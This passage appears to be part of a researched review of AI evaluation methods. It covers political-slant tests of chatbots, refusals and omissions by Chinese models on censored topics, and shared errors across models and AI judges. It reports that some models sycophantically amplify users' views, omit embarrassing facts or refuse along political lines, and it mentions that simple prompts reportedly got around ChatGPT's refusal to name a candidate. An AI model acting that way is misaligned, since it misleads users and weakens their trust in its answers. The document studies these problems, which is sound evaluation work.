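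These percentages show the direction of a preference but not its strength. Grok was more likely to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious controversy, so its choice did not follow a fixed rule. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface, whereas the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to name a candidate. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get around this safeguard. He also found that ChatGPT more often searched for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok concentrated on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. The choice of search terms can slant an answer even if every fact the search returns is correct.

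Most of this research concerns the United States. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), which examines prompt construction as a possible confound, mentions that Claude tended to write mostly US-centric prompts in early trials. Outside the United States, "left" and "right" may not be enough to describe a model's slant. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, gave five models 36,300 invented voter profiles during Japan's 2026 general election. For profiles with left-leaning views, all five converged on the Communist Party. Changing a profile's policy views moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing its demographic details moved them by at most 7. The models were therefore responding to the voter's views, and an evaluator would need a standard for which party best fits those views before calling the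 convergence a bias.

### Mirrored requests

Another approach is to give a model the same task for each political side. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt might ask for an argument supporting the Democrats' healthcare policy, and its partner might ask the same for the Republicans' policy. An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the two answers for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The grader also recorded whether the answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused.

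| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic used its own model to grade its own models on a quality it had trained them to have. It also tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts (the developer's standing instructions), but GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably affect the scores.

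An even-handedness score does not show which side got the better answer. Suppose two models each treat 34 of 100 pairs unequally. The first favours the left in 17 pairs and the right in the other 17, while the second favours the left in all 34. Both would score 66%, although only the second has a consistent lean. The grader has already compared the two answers, so an evaluator could find the direction of any lean by also recording which answer was better.

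OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) varied the political charge of the question instead. Its roughly 500 prompts cover 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". On immigration, for example, the neutral version is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the "conservative charged" version opens with the claim that the country is being invaded. GPT-5 thinking, another OpenAI model, graded each answer from 0 to 1 on whether it dismissed the user's view, amplified it, presented political opinions as the model's own, covered one side selectively, or refused without good reason.

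The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower. Bias was small on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderate on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones. This score, too, combines different errors, because it rises both when an assistant sycophantically amplifies whatever view the user expresses and when it has a fixed slant and presents the same opinion to everyone.

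OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. OpenAI acknowledges that this figure depends heavily on how rarely people ask about politics. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

### Ratings by people of different parties

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. The raters compared answers in pairs without seeing the models' names. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) summarises 180,126 ratings by 10,007 people. Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as favouring Democratic views. Raters saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Adding an instruction to be neutral reduced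 the perceived lean, especially among Republicans. The perceived lean also varied with the topic. People saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions, according to Stanford GSB, the business school where Hall works.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later run covering the major models released by late summer 2025. Grok now ranked as the most left-leaning, and Gemini was again the exception. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than others did, but Democrats also saw it in three of the five models. All groups rated answers they considered unslanted higher in quality than answers that favoured their own party.

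Agreement between raters from opposing parties is useful evidence, because a Democrat who finds an answer too Democratic is unlikely to be judging out of party loyalty. But the ratings measure distance from what Americans see as the middle, which differs between countries and over time. An answer could also look slanted because it reports an unpopular fact. Hall and his colleagues reduced this risk by choosing questions that depend on values and have no clear right answer, so their results are not evidence of false statements.

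In June 2026 the Washington Post put questions from this study to newer models. It limited answers to 30 words, and a reporter coded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Post asked each question five times and found that the share of answers in each category stayed fairly stable. The first three columns of figures below come from reports of the test in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, and the last column is the difference between the left-only and right-only shares.

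| Model | Left only | Both sides | Right only | Net lean to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% | 77 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% | 43 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% | 7 points |

Grok and Gemini have the same net lean, but Grok gave a one-sided answer to nearly three quarters of the questions and Gemini to only 7%. An average over topics would make them look equally neutral. Grok's variation may not be random. The Decoder points out that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, which matches Musk's public stance. Someone who asked only about that subject would get consistently right-leaning answers, however Grok's answers on taxes affected the average.

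OpenAI and Google could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect normal use, in which Claude has more room for context. The 30-word limit probably pushed models towards one side, as a forced choice does, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini fitted both sides into its answer almost every time.

Claude scored about 95% on Anthropic's test and gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers on the Post's, but these results do not contradict each other. A system can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still answer a neutral question from one side. Anthropic's mirrored requests measure whether people of different views get equal help, while the Post's questions measure what a model offers someone who hasn't expressed a view. The Post also tested a newer Claude model.

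### When models grade models

Hall objects to companies using their own models as graders. A model with a political lean from its training may fail to detect that lean in its answers, and he reports that AI ratings of slant often diverge from the public's. He adds that people are unlikely to trust a company that evaluates its own models. Hall also has industry ties, as a paid adviser to Meta, which makes Llama.

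When Anthropic checked its results with other graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the even-handedness judgements compared, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the largest disagreement concerns Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one looked helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The two graders applied different standards of equal treatment, and whether Llama's low score is justified depends partly on which standard is right.

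Graders that agree closely are consistent but may not be accurate, since two models with the same lean would agree about what is neutral. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam et al., 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones. If a grader placed every answer too far to the left by the same small amount, comparisons between models would still be valid, but a claim that one model is neutral would not be, because it depends on where the grader places the neutral point.

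*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the average score of three AI judges with the ratings of three people on 100 responses. The correlation was 0.626, so the judges' scores accounted for about 39% of the variation in the human ratings. The researchers chose the responses from the condition in which the AI judges agreed least, so the judges may match human ratings better in other conditions. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, used judges from different developers to reduce the effect of any shared lean. It also gave the judges an explicit definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's, because models might otherwise apply different definitions.

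### Slant in checkable facts

Chatbots often make factual errors about politics, but an error rate alone is not evidence of slant. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI test in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

Topics that a government censors give better evidence of a slant's direction, because evaluators know in advance which facts the government would prefer to suppress. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, mostly versions from 2023, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused from 10% (ChatGLM) to 60% (BaiChuan) of them, whereas no American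 model refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even excluding refusals.

The Chinese and American models differed less consistently in accuracy. Pan and Xu classed an answer as completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, but the lowest rate among the Chinese models was about 8%, within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. Refusals can lower such rates without making the answers more accurate. A model that refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 8 wrong has an error rate of 8% over all the questions, but 20% over the 40 it answered.

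Only some of these inaccurate answers contained an outright falsehood. One model, for example, described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Other answers disputed the question, such as a reply that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the central fact. An answer about internet censorship described the government as managing the internet "in accordance with the law" and omitted the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.

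That invention could be an ordinary confabulation by a model that knew little about Liu. Asking again would not show whether it was, because a model could give him a different false profession each time and still conceal who he was. It would be more informative to ask about people of similar fame whom no government censors. Pan and Xu made a related comparison with 30 less sensitive topics and found a much smaller difference in refusals between Chinese and American models. General technical weakness therefore can't explain the whole difference on sensitive topics.

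Pan and Xu also found that all the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if censored Chinese text had shaped their training. But the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before China's 2023 rules on generative AI, refused least. This fits the view that regulation matters, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain it, and Pan and Xu stress that their observational study can't establish a cause.

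Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, avoided some of these problems by comparing each model with itself. They gave models political requests that were identical except for whether they concerned China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. General caution would not explain this difference. The design resembles the test for lies that Evans and colleagues proposed, since changing the country's name changes what the developer stands to lose but not the task. A refusal is not a false statement, so the result is evidence of a political boundary, not of lying.

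In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in six languages. They distinguished "hard" censorship, such as refusals and error messages, from "soft" censorship, which leaves out or plays down important facts. Both occurred in models from all the regions, mostly on subjects that concerned the provider's domestic audience, but models rarely combined the two. An evaluator who counted only refusals could therefore give a good score to a model that answers every question but omits the same embarrassing facts each time.

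Models developed outside a state can also slant toward its positions. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate...* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. If the Chinese and English answers make incompatible factual claims, at least one is false. If they differ only in emphasis, both may be accurate, and the evaluator again needs a standard for what a fair answer includes.

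### When equal treatment misleads

Anthropic favours even-handedness because a model that argues more persuasively for one side, or refuses to engage with some arguments, fails to help people form their own judgements. OpenAI bases its standard on trust, because people can use ChatGPT to learn and explore ideas only if they can rely on it to be objective. Hall's argument is about legitimacy. When a question depends on values, there is no correct answer to measure against, and he doesn't want governments or technology executives to choose one for everybody else, so he would ask the public what seems slanted.

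Anthropic, OpenAI and Hall all qualify their calls for balance. Anthropic also asks for factual accuracy, and for multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as bias only where several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user hasn't asked for a single side. Hall wants a model to speak plainly when the evidence is overwhelming. As an example of failure, he cites Gemini declining in February 2024 to say whether Hitler or Musk's internet memes had harmed society more.

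A scoring rule may not account for these exceptions. Anthropic's mirrored requests include questions about what research supports a position, and its grader checks whether the evidence in both answers is similarly strong. If forty good studies support one claim and four support its opposite, accurate answers will present unequal evidence. A model could improve its score by overstating the weaker case or leaving out part of the stronger one.

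False balance increases a model's expected error. Suppose that, given the evidence, a claim has a 90% chance of being true. A model that reports 90% has an expected squared error of $0.9\times0.1^2 + 0.1\times0.9^2 = 0.09$, compared with 0.25 for one that presents the matter as evenly balanced and so implies 50%. The second model appears to favour nobody, but if its balanced treatment always helps the weaker side, it makes a directional error on every such question.

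The number of times a model corrects each party is a misleading measure of slant. If one party makes 30 false claims in a debate and the other makes 10, an accurate fact-checker will correct the first party three times as often. A fairer measure would be the share of each party's false claims that the model lets pass and the share of each party's true claims that it wrongly rejects. Those shares should be similar for both parties, even if the model corrects one party more often.

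An answer can be accurate and still be politically slanted. A model asked about the death penalty could accurately describe wrongful convictions, the cost of appeals and racial disparities in sentencing, but leave out every argument for keeping the death penalty. A fact-checker would find no errors. Evaluators could detect the slant only by considering what the answer omits, and they would have to decide which omissions matter.

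Some critics reject neutrality as a goal. Schaul reports that many scholars consider a middle position to be a position too, and one that tends to benefit the stronger side. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan told him that neutrality is only one value people care about, and that she worries more about harm to vulnerable groups. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so requiring both sides would treat that consensus and those rights as matters of opinion. The scientific part of this objection concerns accuracy, while the part about rights is a moral judgement that many people share. An evaluator who builds that judgement into a score should say so rather than present the score as a measure of truth.

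Many questions combine both kinds of judgement. Whether to raise the minimum wage depends partly on how many jobs would disappear, which economists can study, and partly on how to weigh those jobs against higher pay for everyone else. An evaluator could score the employment claims for accuracy and the treatment of the trade-off for balance, but would still have to decide which sides deserve a hearing. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. A strict symmetry score would reward that answer and mark down all the others.

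## Whether different models make the same mistakes

An error that persists when the question is resampled or reworded may still be specific to one model, in which case a user can expose it by asking another. But if most models make the same error, asking a second model will seem to confirm it. To find out how often this happens, evaluators put the same questions to many models and compare the answers. They mostly use multiple-choice tests, because software can easily check whether two models picked the same option.

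### Measuring agreement on mistakes

Two accurate models agree mainly because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) gives the example of two models that are each right on 90% of questions and whose errors are unrelated. Both are right on 81% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9), so they agree at least that often. If each were right only half the time, they would agree on at least 25%. An evaluator who saw agreement rise as models improved could therefore mistake higher accuracy for more similar errors.

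An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this. It compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance, given their accuracies. But it counts any two wrong answers to a question as agreement, even if one model names Sydney as Australia's capital and the other names Melbourne.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measure how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions that both get wrong. Two models picking at random among the wrong options would match on one in three of these questions if each had four options, and on one in nine if each had ten.

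Goel and colleagues' measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), uses all the questions:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models' answers match, right or wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would match if the models were independent. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has $n$ options, then

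$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}$$

The first term covers matches on the right answer, and the second covers chance matches on a wrong one. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a positive score means they agree more often.

These measures can give very different impressions of the same answers. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. They are both right on 70 questions and both wrong on 10, and on 6 of those 10 they choose the same wrong option.

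| Measure | Calculation | Result | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 76/100 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Error consistency | (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) | 0.38 | 0 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 6/10 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Agreement when either is wrong | 6/30 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| CAPA | (0.76 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) | 0.31 | 0 |

Shared errors affect how far someone who consults both models can trust an answer they agree on. In this example, the models agree on 76 questions and are wrong on 6 of those, or about 8%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 65 questions and be wrong on about 2% of those. An agreed answer is still more reliable than a single model's answer, which is wrong 20% of the time, but it is about four times as likely to be wrong as it would be if the errors were independent.

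CAPA can use the probabilities that a model assigns to the options as well as its final choice. Goel and colleagues allow this because two models are nearly identical if one gives a pair of options 49% and 51% and the other gives them 51% and 49%, even though their top choices differ. As a side effect, random error lowers the score. For example, if a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and one wrong answer 40% on every four-option question, its observed agreement with an exact copy of itself is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$ and its expected agreement is about 0.41, so the CAPA score is only about 0.18. A low score can therefore mean that each model's answers vary a lot, even if the two models have exactly the same tendencies.

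### Attractive options and hard questions

CAPA and the simple one-in-three baseline both assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is seldom true. On a question about Australia's capital, most people who get it wrong will pick Sydney. If 80% of wrong answers go to one option and 10% to each of the other two, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong answer in 66% of the cases where both are wrong ($0.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2$), about twice the one-in-three baseline.

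A model can favor some answer options even when it has little reason to choose them. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions 1,200 times each, without the passages and with the three options in random order. On three of the nine questions, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When Bradley also removed the questions, leaving only the options, the model still chose some far more often than others.

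Two models that both favour option C on multiple-choice questions will often give the same wrong answer without sharing any false belief. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that a preference for certain answer letters was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, after allowing for overall skill. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question. However, the pattern depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller excess remained without it.

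*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) controls for letter preferences by shuffling each model's wrong letters among the questions, to estimate how often models with those preferences would agree by chance. On 46 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 and models from Anthropic's Claude family still tended to choose the same wrong options. There were six questions that all four models tested got wrong. The shared errors were also fairly stable, since on average most of a model's samples gave the same wrong answer. But the test was small and exploratory, and one comparison, based on only 12 questions, was not statistically significant. Shuffling letters also can't correct for wrong options that are attractive because of what the question asks.

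An evaluator can correct for that by using the other models' wrong answers to the same question. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) do this for 38 models. For each pair, they calculate how often two wrong answers from the other 36 models match on a question, and use the average as the pair's baseline. If nearly every model that errs picks Sydney, a pair's shared choice of Sydney counts as little evidence that the two models are alike.

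Whether to make this correction depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone looking for a special connection between two models, such as a common ancestor, should remove the errors that every model makes. The uncorrected rate is more informative for a user checking one chatbot against another, because that user is misled whenever both answer "Sydney", and the mistake is harder to catch when other models make it too.

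Differences in question difficulty cause another problem. Suppose two models answer 100 questions. Both always get the 50 easy ones right, and on the other 50, each is right 60% of the time, independently of the other. Both models are 80% accurate overall, so a baseline that uses only their accuracies predicts 4 joint errors (100 × 0.2 × 0.2). The actual number will average 8 (50 × 0.4 × 0.4), solely because some questions are harder than others.

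*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that a question's difficulty has no meaning apart from a particular set of models and questions, so evaluators can't simply measure it and subtract its effect. If all the models in a small set share a misconception about one topic, an evaluator may classify the questions on that topic as difficult because every model fails them. Correcting for difficulty would then remove the shared error the evaluator was looking for. Conclusions about whether models agree "too much" therefore depend on the choice of baseline and on which models and questions are compared.

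### Evidence from two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues used public records from two leaderboards, websites that rank models by their test scores. The leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face included the answers of 349 open models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM included the answers of 71 models from 15 companies, including closed models, to 14,042 four-option questions.

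On Hugging Face, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% for random choices among the wrong options. On HELM, the figures were 60% and 33%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face exceeded the random rate, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. One model's wrong answer therefore helps predict the wrong answers of others. The results don't show how much of this agreement comes from a few tempting options, because the baselines treat all wrong options as equally attractive.

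Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. An evaluator who assumed that models from different companies make independent errors would have been badly wrong about this pair.

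The researchers then estimated which features of a pair of models were associated with higher agreement on errors. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, where architectural details were often unavailable, a shared developer added 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there. The estimates imply agreement of about 74% between two models from different companies if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average, and about 52% if each is one standard deviation less accurate.

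Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with CAPA. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups, and the trend was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend. However, their data came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so the two studies are not fully independent.

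The trend also depends on how agreement is measured. When Kim and colleagues counted every question that at least one of the two models got wrong, average agreement was about 24% on both leaderboards. It still rose with accuracy on HELM, but on Hugging Face their estimates imply about 26% agreement whether both models are one standard deviation above average in accuracy or one below. Level agreement would still mean that more accurate models are more alike relative to chance, because the chance rate under this measure falls as accuracy rises. Two independent models that are each wrong on 40% of four-option questions would match on about 8% of the questions that either got wrong, while two that are each wrong on 10% would match on about 2%.

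Better models could also match more often because they know more. On a four-option question, a model that can rule out two of the three wrong options has only one wrong option left. Two models that rule out the same two options will always match when they are both wrong, even if each is guessing between the remaining two. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that existing measures, including CAPA, can't account for some wrong answers being closer to the truth than others. Some of the similarity between strong models may therefore come from partial knowledge rather than shared misconceptions.

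In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés suited job descriptions. The researchers rated some of the cases by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. The errors of two models from different companies had an average correlation of about 0.65. Kim and colleagues note that such ratings are subjective. A correlation could mean that the models share a bias, but it could equally mean that the human raters had unusual standards and the models did not.

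### Faulty answer keys

Models can also appear to share an error when the test's answer key is wrong. If two models both give the true answer to a question whose official answer is false, grading software will record matching mistakes.

Bradley compared the answers of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On 160 of the questions, all 37 models gave a wrong answer. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100%. On one question all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did. For six of these seven questions, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct.

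Bradley calls such cases exceptional and says that most questions have a single, correctly labelled answer. Seven questions can't explain much of the agreement among models that typically shared several thousand errors. But an evaluator searching for widespread falsehoods might look for near-unanimity, and in this test near-unanimity mostly pointed to defective questions.

Faulty answer keys can also make more accurate models seem to agree more in their errors, because they account for a larger share of a good model's recorded errors. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, and the official answer to 30 of them is wrong. Assume that models always give the same, correct answer to those 30, and that when two models are both genuinely wrong, they choose the same answer a third of the time. Two weak models that lose marks on the same 300 questions will match on 120 of them (30 + 270/3),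 or 40%. Two strong models that lose marks on the same 60 will match on 40 (30 + 30/3), or 67%, even though the match rate for genuine errors is the same in both pairs. This may explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement, but finding out how much would require checking the keys.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates and suggests that errors in the answer key are not the main reason models appear to make the same mistakes. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible errors in the key, and removing them changed the average error across models by only 5.3%. The models still tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction. The study can't determine whether this came from similar training text or from something about the questions, and its results apply to small models.

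### Why few repeated errors recur in another model

When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 42% or 60% of the time, depending on the leaderboard. This seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that Llama3.1-70B also consistently made 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors.

The percentages have different denominators. Tan and colleagues count all the questions on which Qwen made a self-consistent error, including those Llama got right, whereas Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose Llama is wrong on 20% of the questions Tan and colleagues count and, when it is wrong, gives the same answer as Qwen 60% of the time. The models then make the same error on 12% of those questions (0.2 × 0.6), although they agree on 60% of the ones they both get wrong.

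Tan and colleagues' stricter definition lowers the figure further, because Llama must also repeat the error in all its samples. If Llama did so for four fifths of the matching errors, the 12% would fall to 9.6%. These inputs are invented, so the result equals the real figure only by coincidence, but the example shows that the two findings are compatible.

The format of the questions also affects how often models make the same mistake. The models in Tan and colleagues' test wrote their own answers, so a wrong date could be any year. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, and some may seem especially plausible. The higher agreement on leaderboards may therefore be partly due to the options offered.

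But open-ended questions don't guarantee independent errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors in different models' estimates, although the models had no options to choose from. By the formula for correlated sources, 30 such estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones. If the true value is 100 and two models answer 500 and 800, an evaluator who counts identical answers will find no match, but both answers are far too high. Tan and colleagues' method would miss this kind of shared bias.

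The 9.6% is also a share of only one model's errors. If Qwen made 200 self-consistent errors and Llama, which is larger, made 100, an overlap of 19 questions would be 9.5% of Qwen's errors but 19% of Llama's. A developer choosing a second model to check the first needs the overlap as a share of the first model's errors.

Asking a second model is still a useful way for users to catch a falsehood that the first model repeats. But if the second model is also wrong, there is a substantial chance that it will give the same answer, which makes the falsehood look well supported.

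Comparing models can also give an evaluator some evidence about honesty. If models from competing developers all give the same wrong birthday for a poet, the cause is more likely to be a common source or a faulty question than a motive, because no developer gains from the error. If only one company's model misstates the safety record of that company's products, the evaluator has more reason to look for a motive. Neither pattern is proof, because competitors can share an incentive and a single model's error may come from ignorance.

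### Whether models that write differently fail separately

An evaluator who wants a second model with different weaknesses can't rely on the developer's name. Tieman and Markou tested whether differences in how models write predict which pairs fail together. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. The same models then answered every question five times in ten unrelated benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and hard science questions. These models are newer than those in the leaderboard studies and include versions of GPT-5.6.

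They measured differences in writing with a file compressor, a program that shortens text by exploiting patterns in it. If two texts share patterns, the compressor can shorten them further when it processes them together. With $C(x)$ and $C(y)$ as the compressed lengths of the two texts and $C(xy)$ as the compressed length of both joined together, the distance between them is

$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

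Two texts that compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and 1,700 together have a distance of (1,700 − 1,000)/1,200, or about 0.58. Identical texts would score close to 0. This distance also depends on which characters the texts contain, so Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation after shuffling the bytes in each response. They then subtracted the part of the distance that could be predicted from the shuffled texts. The remainder reflects the order of the text, such as recurring phrases and ways of organising an answer.

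Each model answered every question five times, so any two models have 25 pairings of answers per question. Shared failure is the number of pairings in which both models gave the same wrong answer, as a share of those in which at least one was wrong. This share was then corrected for chance with the baseline drawn from the other 36 models.

Pairs of models that wrote more differently tended to share fewer failures. The rank correlation between difference in writing and shared failures averaged −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), after controlling for the models' accuracy and how similar their responses were in meaning, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. A correlation of −1 would mean that ranking the pairs from most to least different in writing also ranked them from fewest to most shared failures. The result is fairly surprising because the writing was compared on open-ended prompts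 unrelated to the benchmarks.

The relationship is weak, however. The squared correlation is about 0.05, so differences in writing account for only about 5% of the remaining variation in how pairs rank on shared failure. The interval excluded zero on only four of the ten benchmarks. The interval for the average may be too narrow, because it was calculated as if the benchmarks were independent, although all ten tested the same 38 models.

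The result also depends on the correction for characters. Before that correction, more distant pairs shared slightly more failures (0.101 with accuracy controlled), and after it they shared fewer (−0.148). Tieman and Markou take this reversal as a sign that the correction isolates something important about how the models produce text. A sceptic could reply that researchers should repeat a result on new models before relying on it if one processing step changes its sign.

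Even if the correlation holds up, it does not prove that differences in writing make models less likely to fail together. A third factor, such as training data, could affect both. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more accurate or helps it catch more false statements. Their measure of shared failure also doesn't distinguish getting the same questions wrong from giving the same wrong answers. A developer could use the method to shortlist a second model, but would still have to test whether the two make different errors.

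### Shared errors in AI judges

Shared errors matter especially when one model grades another. In one setup, Kim and colleagues used the judge's own answers as the answer key, so a model got credit whenever it agreed with the judge. The judges overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves and understated the accuracy of more accurate ones.

A judge model that marks answers by comparing them with its own can overrate a weaker model and underrate a stronger one. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model is right on 60. Both are right on 55 questions and both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on 9 of those 15, the judge will credit the weaker model with 64 correct answers (55 + 9), four too many. If they gave the same wrong answer on only 5, the total would be 60, which happens to be correct. If a stronger model is right on 90 questions,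 76 that the judge also gets right and 14 that it gets wrong, the judge will mark those 14 answers as errors. Even if the two models also share 4 wrong answers, the stronger model will score only 80 (76 + 4).

The inflation was often larger for models from the judge's own company. An honesty evaluation that used such a judge could miss falsehoods that a developer's models share. Kim and colleagues recommend checking every combination of judge and model against questions with known answers, because a single correction for the judge would not suit all the models it grades.

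Goel and colleagues had language models judge free-text answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% against 41%. Across 39 models, the nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between score and similarity remained positive for every judge, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65.

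Excluding a judge's own answers from a ranking therefore isn't enough to make the ranking fair, because the judge may also favour other models that share its errors. Goel and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational. To establish a cause, researchers would need a way to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and none exists yet.

Several AI judges provide less evidence than the same number of independent judges because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only if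 the researchers ignored the shared errors.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Correlated errors are one reason, but a vote can also do worse than the best model because the others are much weaker. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, from which the study concludes that the group collectively "knows" the answer. That inference is doubtful, because if 15 models guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

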